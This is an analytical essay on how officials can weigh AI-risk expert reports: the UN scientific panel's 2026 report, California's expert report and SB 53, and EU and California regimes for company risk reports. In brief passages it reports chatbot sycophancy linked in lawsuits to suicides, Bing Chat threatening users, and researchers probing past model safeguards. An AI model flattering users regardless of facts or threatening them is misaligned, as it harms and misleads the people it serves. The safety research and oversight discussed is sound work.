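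A joint figure can cause problems because officials use one report for many decisions. The figure might suit the agency that sets the general limit but badly mislead one that has to protect pregnant workers, for whom it matters a great deal if a third of the panel thinks the figure is too high. If the disagreement comes out later, the experts may also lose the credibility they were trying to protect.

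Beatty's criticism does not fully apply to the International AI Safety Report, which repeatedly states that experts disagree. Its main omission is how many experts hold each view. This can also mislead, because "some think this, others think that" suggests an even split even if nine experts in ten are on one side. Tobacco companies would have benefited from such wording. Surveys of the kind Bommasani proposes for NeurIPS would help, provided that the organisers published the questions and the numbers.

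Another way to deal with disagreement is to look for what both sides can accept. AI researchers from several countries did this at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio co-wrote it, as did Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. It divides research problems into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

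People agree on questions much more easily than on answers. A researcher who thinks loss of control is likely wants better monitoring to prevent it, and one who thinks it very unlikely may want the same monitoring to show that he is right or to catch ordinary faults. An official deciding which research to fund can therefore use the Singapore list with some confidence. But the list won't help her tell her minister how likely a disaster is, because people with completely different estimates could have signed it.

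## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, which published its first report on 1 July 2026. A health ministry official who doubts the biological finding can't get a second opinion from that report, because the only source it cites on AI and biological threats is an earlier publication in Bengio's own series. The Panel has its own evidence on many other subjects, but its members had only about three months to assemble it, and the executive summary omits some of their caveats.

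### Choosing the members

The UN General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, wanted them fully included in shaping AI governance, while the EU stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for that bloc, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when the two get out of balance.

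Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. He said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint all 40 for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

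The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and, AP (2026) reported, complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen its members. The Panel had not written anything yet, so neither objection was about science. The complaint about transparency has some force. Guterres's account doesn't explain why these 40 were better than the other 2,560 or so. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, one of the three reviewing bodies, also runs the Panel's secretariat. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the envoy who later praised the report as "independently verified".

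Ukraine abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this could be a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone, and an official can learn very little about any particular member from the 117 votes in favour.

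The Panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The Panel describes their fields as core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. The report lists only names and countries, so an official looking for a specialist in biological weapons would have to research the names.

The list also leaves out employers. The UN (2026) press release about the report described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". But Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral has held a senior research post at Google DeepMind. The report's disclaimer is more careful, stating only that members serve in their personal capacities. As UN experts on mission, they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from anyone. That promise is useful,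 but it doesn't prevent members from sharing the views of AI held by their colleagues at work.

### What the mandate allows

The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It must produce a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may also produce shorter briefs on particular themes. It presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the same resolution created.

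The resolution limits the Panel to non-military uses of AI, so its members left out autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemical and biological technologies. This leaves a gap for health officials, who would have to respond to an outbreak whether a state's weapons programme or a terrorist caused it.

The Panel's report combines the broad subject matter of the slow UN report that Pouget and colleagues proposed for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 with the yearly schedule of the scientist-led report they also proposed. Governments created the Panel and appointed its members, but the members had "full discretion" over the content. Government delegations didn't have to approve the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so an official can't treat a sentence in the report as one that governments with opposed interests examined and accepted.

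The members didn't always avoid prescribing policy. They write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that institutions must respond to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. They may be right about all of this, but the UN hosts their secretariat, so these passages offer little independent support for the proposals.

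### Three months of work

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They organised their findings under seven headings, from the science of AI to governance. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three editors from the United Nations University supported them, and the editors answered to the Panel on the substance of the text. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, but the report doesn't give the amounts.

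The panel's report doesn't mention any outside reviewers either. The members say that consultation with external experts will follow. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, had many outside reviewers, including AI companies. Without company reviewers, no developer could ask for gentler wording, but there were also fewer people to catch mistakes.

A careful outsider could have caught several mistakes in the Panel's report. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". The reference list includes the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers. In a passage on cybersecurity, the Panel reports that AI raised the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from about 20 to 30 a month to 423, and calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase is more than 1,300%.

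The Panel makes a more misleading mistake about jobs. The body of its report cites a study by the economist David Autor and colleagues for the finding that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, this becomes "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". Besides changing the percentage and the year, the summary omits that the figure covers only the United States, so a labour minister in Kenya could think it includes her own country.

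None of these slips affects a major conclusion, and the Panel called the report preliminary. But the slips suggest that nobody had time to compare the summary with the body sentence by sentence.

### What "broad consensus" covers

According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The consensus therefore applies to the report as a whole and implies little about how many members agree with any one sentence.

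Suppose a report contains 100 findings, and each of its 40 authors rejects five of them. Every author agrees with 95% of the report, which most people would call broad agreement. If the rejections are spread evenly, each finding has 38 supporters. But if all the authors reject the same five, nobody believes those five. This is unlikely in practice, because somebody would suggest deleting them. A less extreme overlap is quite possible, since people tend to disagree about the same controversial subjects, and authors with a deadline may let a doubtful sentence pass.

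An official can therefore infer that no objection to a finding was strong enough to keep it out, but not that 38 members, or even 21, believe it. She can reasonably assume that an uncontroversial statement (for example, that AI works worse in most languages than in English) has wider support than a statement about catastrophic risk.

The British representative had anticipated this problem in February. According to the UN's record of the appointment debate, he urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The July report describes how often the members met but not how they settled disagreements.

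A submission from Oxford in 2025 had proposed two-thirds votes and notes of dissent. The report contains no notes of dissent and doesn't mention any votes. Including dissents and vote results would have helped readers. If the Panel had marked a sentence as having passed by a two-thirds vote, the official would know that at least 27 of the 40 members supported it. She would also know that members disagreed about the sentence and roughly how much, although the 27 members' judgments would not be independent of one another.

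The Panel understands the resolution's purpose to include recording scientific disagreement, and its members do record disagreements between studies. For example, one American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The results might also differ because the studies looked at different groups of workers with different methods, but readers can't tell whether any of the members thought so.

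### Two findings traced to their sources

The executive summary has no references, so an official who wants to know what supports a sentence has to find the matching passage in the body of the report. This is harder for officials who read neither English nor French, because the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in those two.

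One of the better-supported findings is that the United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that "according to recent estimates" the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. In the body of the report, the Panel specifies that the estimate is for 2025, is based on where the machines are located, and includes only the largest *known* ones.

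The source is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It included the systems the researchers could find, which aren't necessarily the 500 most powerful. Elsewhere in the body of the report, a caption makes a stronger claim than the executive summary, that the United States hosts "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity".

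The general conclusion still holds. The Panel also reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. But an official should not treat the 75% figure as a measurement of the whole world, especially if she suspects that some countries hide their machines better than others.

The second finding concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI chatbots to agree with their users regardless of the facts. The Panel writes in the executive summary that sycophancy "has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths", but in the body it writes that lawsuits *allege* that chatbots contributed to suicides. Its sources include a news report about such a lawsuit and a mother's testimony to the US Senate about the death of her 14-year-old son.

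Nobody disputes that these people died, but whether the chatbots helped cause their deaths is disputed, and readers can easily take "documented" to mean that they did. The Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. With so many users, some people would die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if the conversations made no difference. To show that the chatbots contributed, investigators would need the full conversations and medical histories, and preferably a comparison with similar people who had not used chatbots.

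The allegations may still be true, and courts may establish some of them. Other parts of the finding have better support. The Panel cites experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic chatbots made people more dependent on them. Given the stakes, a regulator could reasonably require safeguards on this evidence, but she should not tell parliament that scientists have shown sycophancy causes deaths.

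The UN's publicity for the report dropped more of its qualifications. UN News repeated the phrase about documented deaths without mentioning that the body of the report describes allegations. It also said that AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks. The Panel had written that they would do so if the current rate of improvement continued.

### Citing a finding and verifying it

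Gill said the findings on AI's unequal benefits were "independently verified". According to him, the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. The Panel's members never claimed to have verified this, which was outside their mandate to analyse existing research.

A citation shows where a finding was reported. A good author also reads the source to check that it supports the sentence. Verifying the finding itself takes more work, such as repeating the measurement, reanalysing the data, or collecting new data that could contradict it. The panel's members do not describe doing any of this. They had three months and 386 references, so even checking that every source supported the text would have been difficult.

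For example, in a passage on health, the Panel reports that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in diagnosing patients at first contact, and that "a comparable foreign solution" reached 85%. The Panel names neither product. It cites an article in the magazine *Scientific Computing World* about a product from the health business of Sber, a majority state-owned Russian bank. Readers who don't look up the reference won't know that the finding concerns a Russian company, or that the source is a magazine article instead of a scientific paper. The word "foreign" makes little sense in a UN report and may have come from the company.

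Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov also concerned a state-owned bank, which the UN's record doesn't name. The report doesn't show who suggested the example, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict of interest Ukraine feared influenced the choice.

Members also cite their own research. Anna Korhonen, the Finnish member, co-wrote the paper behind the estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems, and Bilal Mateen, from Pakistan, is the first author of the study the Panel cites on AI support for clinicians in Kenya. This is normal for a panel of active researchers, who know their own work best. But the Panel's endorsement is an independent check on the research only if other members examined it.

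Gill's general point is probably right. The Panel supports it with studies from several fields and with the history of electricity and computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work around them. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. An official can accept the conclusion on this evidence. Calling it "verified" adds no evidence, and if she repeats that word to her minister, she will be claiming more than the Panel did.

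### When agreement between the two reports counts

Five of the Panel's 40 members contributed to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the report, Hoda Heidari was one of its writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel. Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel.

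This overlap is fairly small. Bengio also has less power at the UN, where the members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In principle, 35 people who had not worked on the earlier report could have examined its findings critically.

The shared sources matter more. The Panel cites Bengio's series in eight places, on subjects including the pace of AI progress, companies' control over safety tests and the misuse of openly available models. When the two reports agree on one of these points, the Panel may just be repeating Bengio and colleagues.

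On biological threats, the body of the United Nations report relies entirely on Bengio and colleagues. Its only reference on the subject is to an update they published in October 2025, between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions of their report. In its list of evidence gaps, the Panel writes that "studies show" that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but it doesn't cite any of these studies. It adds that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

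That sentence is firmer than the one the health official started with, which was that tests "could not rule out" that AI models would help novices. The evidence may have grown stronger between February and July, as she might assume from reading the two reports in order, but the Panel gives her no way to find out. By Goldman's reasoning, the Panel's agreement adds little unless its members examined the finding critically, and nothing in the report suggests that they did. She should treat the two reports as a single source on this point and go back to the companies' tests.

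When the Panel and the International AI Safety Report agree, their agreement is stronger support for a claim if the Panel has used different evidence. Both warn about AI and cyberattacks, for example, but the Panel could draw on an account that Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, published in May 2026, after the latest Safety Report, about fixing flaws in the browser. Mozilla used a model from Anthropic to find the flaws, so it isn't completely independent, but it had to repair them in its own product and had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate what the model could do.

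### How governments have treated the Panel

The Panel's report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN expected more than 30 Panel members to attend. Governments were there to discuss AI policy and didn't have to accept or reject the findings as they would at an IPCC session. Their actions at the UN in New York show their attitude to the Panel more clearly.

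In September, the American representative told the Security Council that the United States opposed global governance of AI and would not hand responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Two months later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted on a Russian draft resolution co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The sponsors promised support for the Panel and the Dialogue in the draft's title, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

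The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected. The two Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release, gave 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

America's European allies were among the 117 countries that voted in February to appoint the Panel's members, and they may have opposed the Russian draft for reasons other than a loss of support for the Panel. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries disliked its passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, though he is not a neutral source on their motives. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any government voted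 against the draft because it thought one of the Panel's findings was false.

The vote is therefore no reason to trust the Panel's science less. But it does weaken one reason officials give for using such reports: they provide a common set of facts for negotiations. Delegations arguing over who may sponsor a resolution about the Panel will find it harder to treat its report as neutral. The Panel's next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

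## The California expert report of 2025 and the law that followed

California's expert report of June 2025 is a rare case where there is a record of what officials did with the advice, because a law followed within about three months. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after vetoing an AI safety bill, and in September 2025 he signed another, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law includes most of the report's advice on making AI companies disclose information, but very little of its advice on having outsiders check that information.

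### The veto and the request

Senator Scott Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. When Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Members of Congress from California had already complained to him that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Transformer observed that many of the people suddenly calling for "evidence-based policy" were critics of SB 1047 and sceptical of catastrophic risks.

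Newsom then asked three people for a report: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of an AI institute at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. According to Wiener's office, Newsom wanted "workable guardrails" and an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

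Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto. She had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs, which the report doesn't mention next to her name. An official might therefore have expected the group to oppose new duties for AI companies, but it favoured several. By Goldman's reasoning, such unexpected advice is more informative. The official should be more suspicious where the group advises against strict measures.

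### Drafts, comments and changes

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. All 23 contributors worked at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. They sent a draft to 24 reviewers, including Bengio, Narayanan and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security. Eleven of the reviewers also worked at Berkeley or Stanford, four of them in the college that Chayes runs. Those eleven may still have been tough critics, but an official shouldn't count all 24 reviewers as outsiders.

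The group took most of its account of AI's capabilities and risks from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, to which several of its members had contributed. It added newer evidence, much of it from companies. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The group also cited a test by researchers outside OpenAI, in which the company's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists.

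The same passage misstates why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Bommasani and colleagues write that the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", when in fact it could not rule out that they *were* needed. A health ministry official who already knew the finding would spot the mistake, but someone reading about it for the first time might not.

On 18 March 2025 the group published the draft and gave the public three weeks to comment. It received more than 60 submissions, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. The California Governor's Office (2025) called this "robust public participation". That slightly overstates what a three-week comment period allows, but neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel has described a similar round of public comment on its drafts.

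The group promised not to publish or attribute individual responses, so its report gives readers only a summary of them. Some commenters published their own, including the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The comment form also asked where people saw difficulty in reaching scientific consensus. The final report doesn't set out the answers, which would have been useful to officials.

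Bommasani and colleagues list the main changes they made after the comments and a further review. They added evidence of risk, acknowledged that the First Amendment may limit compulsory disclosure, and mentioned whistleblower protection for people who aren't employees. They also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that companies should report.

The report deals with disagreements unevenly. It handles "compute thresholds", which limit a law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, fairly well. Some commenters thought these thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The final version gives arguments on both sides: developers can estimate computation before they train a model, which helps them prepare, but computation is a poor guide to risk. The report concludes that a law should not rely on computation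 alone and should perhaps use it only as a first filter.

On other questions, readers can see the objection but not the answer. The report compares AI with tobacco and oil, whose producers hid what they knew about the harm their products caused. Some commenters replied that AI companies are more open, since they publish safety reports and test results. The authors kept the comparison and wrote that they didn't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives. They say they disagree with "many" of the criticisms, but rarely say which ones or why.

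Several commenters doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. The group listed this among subjects outside its scope. That was unfortunate, because its main proposal depends on someone being able to use the information companies disclose.

The final report contains no dissents by its authors. It states that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, without taking a side. It argues that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences, and it recommends measures that would produce better evidence whether or not they are right.

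### Trust but verify

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so a government should use their knowledge, but it should also make sure others can check their claims. In the earlier cases, an official who cannot audit a summary by the climate panel or the UN Panel looks for reasons to trust its authors. Under the Californian approach, she instead helps write a law that requires companies to produce evidence, which people with more expertise can then check for her.

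A company that publishes its safety rules and the results of its tests on biological risks has made claims that could turn out to be false. Its employees can report that it broke the rules, if the law protects them from retaliation. Outside researchers can repeat some of the tests on the released model. Reports of accidents and misuse can show that a risk was greater than the company thought. The official doesn't need to understand virology to use these checks, but she does need to find out whether anybody has made them.

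The report uses history to argue that disclosure alone is not enough. Tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. Oil companies did much the same with global warming, which they had projected quite accurately. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessments could have given policymakers better evidence earlier. They picked cases that suit this argument, as some commenters pointed out, but the cases do show that companies with expertise are not always honest.

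The report also cites a 2024 index of transparency at 14 large AI developers, which averaged 47% on risks, 31% on what they did to reduce them, and 15% on the effects of their models after release. Bommasani helped create the index. The scores depend on what its creators chose to count, so the generally low level of disclosure is more informative than the exact percentages.

Outside testing also faces a legal obstacle. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards risk losing access or being sued. The report therefore recommends a "safe harbor", a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommends that companies disclose how long outside evaluators had access, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish bad results. An official could use these facts without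 understanding anything else about the test.

### What the law includes

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two law firms' summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), describe it as mainly a disclosure law, with civil penalties that the state attorney general can enforce. The table compares the law with the report.

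| Subject | Recommendation in the report | Provision in SB 53 | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, security and testing | Make developers publish more | Developers publish safety frameworks and information about new models | Good |
| Training data and effects after release | Make developers and distributors publish more | None | None |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Compulsory reports from developers, and a channel for the public | Good |
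| Whistleblowers | Protect them, and consider including contractors | Protects employees who assess or manage the risks, but not contractors | Partial |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage it and protect researchers legally | Developers disclose their use of outside evaluators, but don't have to use any | Weak |
| Which developers the law covers | Avoid general measures of company size, and don't use computation alone | Uses computation, with heavier duties for companies with high revenue | Partial |
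| Public computing cluster | Outside the report's scope | Establishes one, called CalCompute | Not from the report |

SB 53's channel for the public closely follows the report's proposal for a mixed system. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* also describes this channel. SB 53 has no provision on training data, but the omission is less serious because California had passed a separate law on that subject in 2024.

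SB 53's weak provision on outside evaluation matters much more. The law gives officials more company claims to read and makes it riskier for companies to lie in them, but it doesn't require independent evaluators to repeat any tests. It also doesn't give researchers the safe harbor. If a company honestly reports a badly designed test of biological risk, whistleblowers may have nothing to report, and the mistake could go undetected until another laboratory finds it or something goes wrong.

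The report also gives mixed support to the revenue limit, which Industry Insider puts at $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues warned that small companies can build influential and risky models, citing China's DeepSeek as an example, but also wrote that a revenue limit may be appropriate if lawmakers want to spare start-ups. Both lawmakers with that aim and their critics could therefore cite the report.

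### Learning, citing and settling a dispute

An official can learn from a report and change what she believes or wants to do. She can also cite it to support a decision she has already made. Or two sides that disagree can use it to settle their dispute, because both can accept the experts' recommendations. Since a politician ends up praising the report in every case, these uses can look alike to outsiders.

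There is only modest evidence that Wiener learned from the expert report. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, then added the main disclosure duties in July, about three weeks after the final report. The timing suggests that the report affected what he thought he could pass, but he had wanted such duties all along. The public reporting channel is more likely to be something he learned from the report.

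Newsom may have learned more, but this is hard to establish. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which contained some disclosure duties, and in 2025 he signed disclosure duties into law. But SB 1047 also contained much stricter duties, so he may never have objected to disclosure. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) writes of oversight of "the use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI. The same phrase appears in the report's executive summary, so someone in his office had probably read at least that part of the report.

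Newsom also cited the report to support his decision. When he signed the law, the California Governor's Office (2025) published a statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Their wording was careful and accurate, but he had already made up his mind. The statement showed the public that the experts approved of the law but contained no new evidence about AI.

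The record best supports the third use, settling a dispute. Newsom had rejected Wiener's bill partly for lack of evidence, and then chose experts to provide that evidence. Wiener could return with a bill that followed their advice, which Newsom could hardly reject without also rejecting the experts he had chosen. After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

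The title of KQED's article suggests another explanation. SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, and Wiener's office said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. Companies may therefore have opposed it less, and Newsom might have signed a similar bill even without an expert report.

The two politicians agreed on duties they could both accept without settling how likely a catastrophe is. This was possible because someone who thinks the risk is small can still support disclosure if it imposes little burden. An official in another country can therefore cite SB 53 as evidence that such a compromise is possible, but not as evidence that the report's findings about biological weapons are correct.

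### How much evidence policy should require

The compromise also left open how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI, which researchers had been arguing about since the fight over SB 1047. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, Li and 15 others, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". It warned that major laws could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risks, and called for more research, more transparency and better monitoring of AI's effects.

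Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from getting that evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Companies that would have to obey new rules fund much of the research. Someone who looks only at existing evidence will therefore tend to miss certain risks.

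Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they document. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of models, risk assessments by developers and by independent third parties, and incident reports.

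By Rudner's reasoning, too, a ban needs much better evidence than a reporting duty, because an unnecessary ban might keep a useful medical tool off the market, while an unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time.

They also explain why voluntary disclosure may not be enough. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that looks hard for risks and records them honestly may be worse off than one that doesn't look. Requiring every developer to document its risks removes this disadvantage.

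Other parts of their case are weaker. They ask readers to guess whether quotations calling for more evidence come from the AI debate or from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations do sound alike, but "we need more evidence" is sometimes true, and the people who said it about tobacco were wrong because good evidence already existed. They also call the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible. The Californian report cites an estimate that handling compulsory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though its authors expect the benefits to be much larger.

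Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 authors' interests, finding that five of the 17, including Li, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The authors later added a note that several of them had other affiliations, but it didn't name any. The ties don't refute the authors' argument, but readers who couldn't judge it for themselves needed to know about them.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Bommasani and his colleagues cite both articles in the Californian report when they recommend policies that generate evidence. In July 2025 the 17 authors published a revised version of their own article, adding Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer as authors. They now warned that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction on tobacco and climate change, and recommended that governments require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. They also listed their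 outside interests, including Li's position at World Labs and Cuéllar's seat on the board of the AI company Inflection, neither of which the Californian report had mentioned.

They still differ over compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues think that these may be the only practical choice until governments can evaluate models well and that a mistake matters little if the only result is unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues are more worried about missing risky models that need less computation. Both could be right if a law used computation to decide who must file a report and better tests to decide who faces restrictions.

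Neither side has explained how much evidence would justify those restrictions. The revised article suggests that governments decide in advance which findings should lead to which measures. For example, a health ministry could announce that it will seek stricter controls on a model if an independent study finds that novices complete a set share of the steps towards a weapon with its help, and far fewer with the internet alone. People who disagree about what the study will find could still agree on the plan. Because they would choose the share before knowing the result, it would be harder for them to pick a number that suits their side.

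## Risk reports that AI companies write for regulators

SB 53 gave legal force to documents that AI companies had been publishing voluntarily, and European law had done much the same two months earlier. Developers write these reports about their own models, so officials have more reason to distrust them than reports by academic panels. But officials also have legal safeguards that the panels can't offer, since in some places the government can now fine a company for misleading it, and in the EU it can demand the evidence behind a report.

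### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. They can do this by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the chapter, so the chapter probably addresses some of the same concerns as the International AI Safety Report.

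A company that follows the code sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report covers:

- what the model can do and how the company intends it to operate, a requirement that GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* discusses;
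- why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what conditions it would stop thinking so;
- the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports by independent outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using any.

The random samples may be the most useful item. A virologist who reads five complete answers can judge whether the company marked them sensibly, which she can't do from an average score. Five answers are too few to check the average, but the AI Office can ask for more.

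The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can also make a company restrict or recall a model.

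This comes closer to a real audit than anything in the earlier cases, provided that the AI Office has people who can carry one out. But an official in Kenya or Canada has no right to read a Model Report. She knows only that someone in Brussels could have objected to it, and the absence of an objection should reassure her only if she knows that someone qualified read the report.

### What California and other states receive

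California requires companies to publish more but can demand less from them. SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the framework includes the company's own danger thresholds, and the company must review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. The state therefore holds companies to standards they wrote themselves.

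Developers also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Large developers must include their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a company can put all this in its system card, so a document that researchers used to read out of interest can now serve as a legal filing.

Every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries stay secret because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. They cover models that a company may never sell and that outsiders can't test. The office mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, so it would have to hire or borrow people who can judge the summaries.

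| | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published by the company | At most a summary of the Model Report | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
| Sent to the regulator in confidence | The full Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports |
| Specific power to test the model | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

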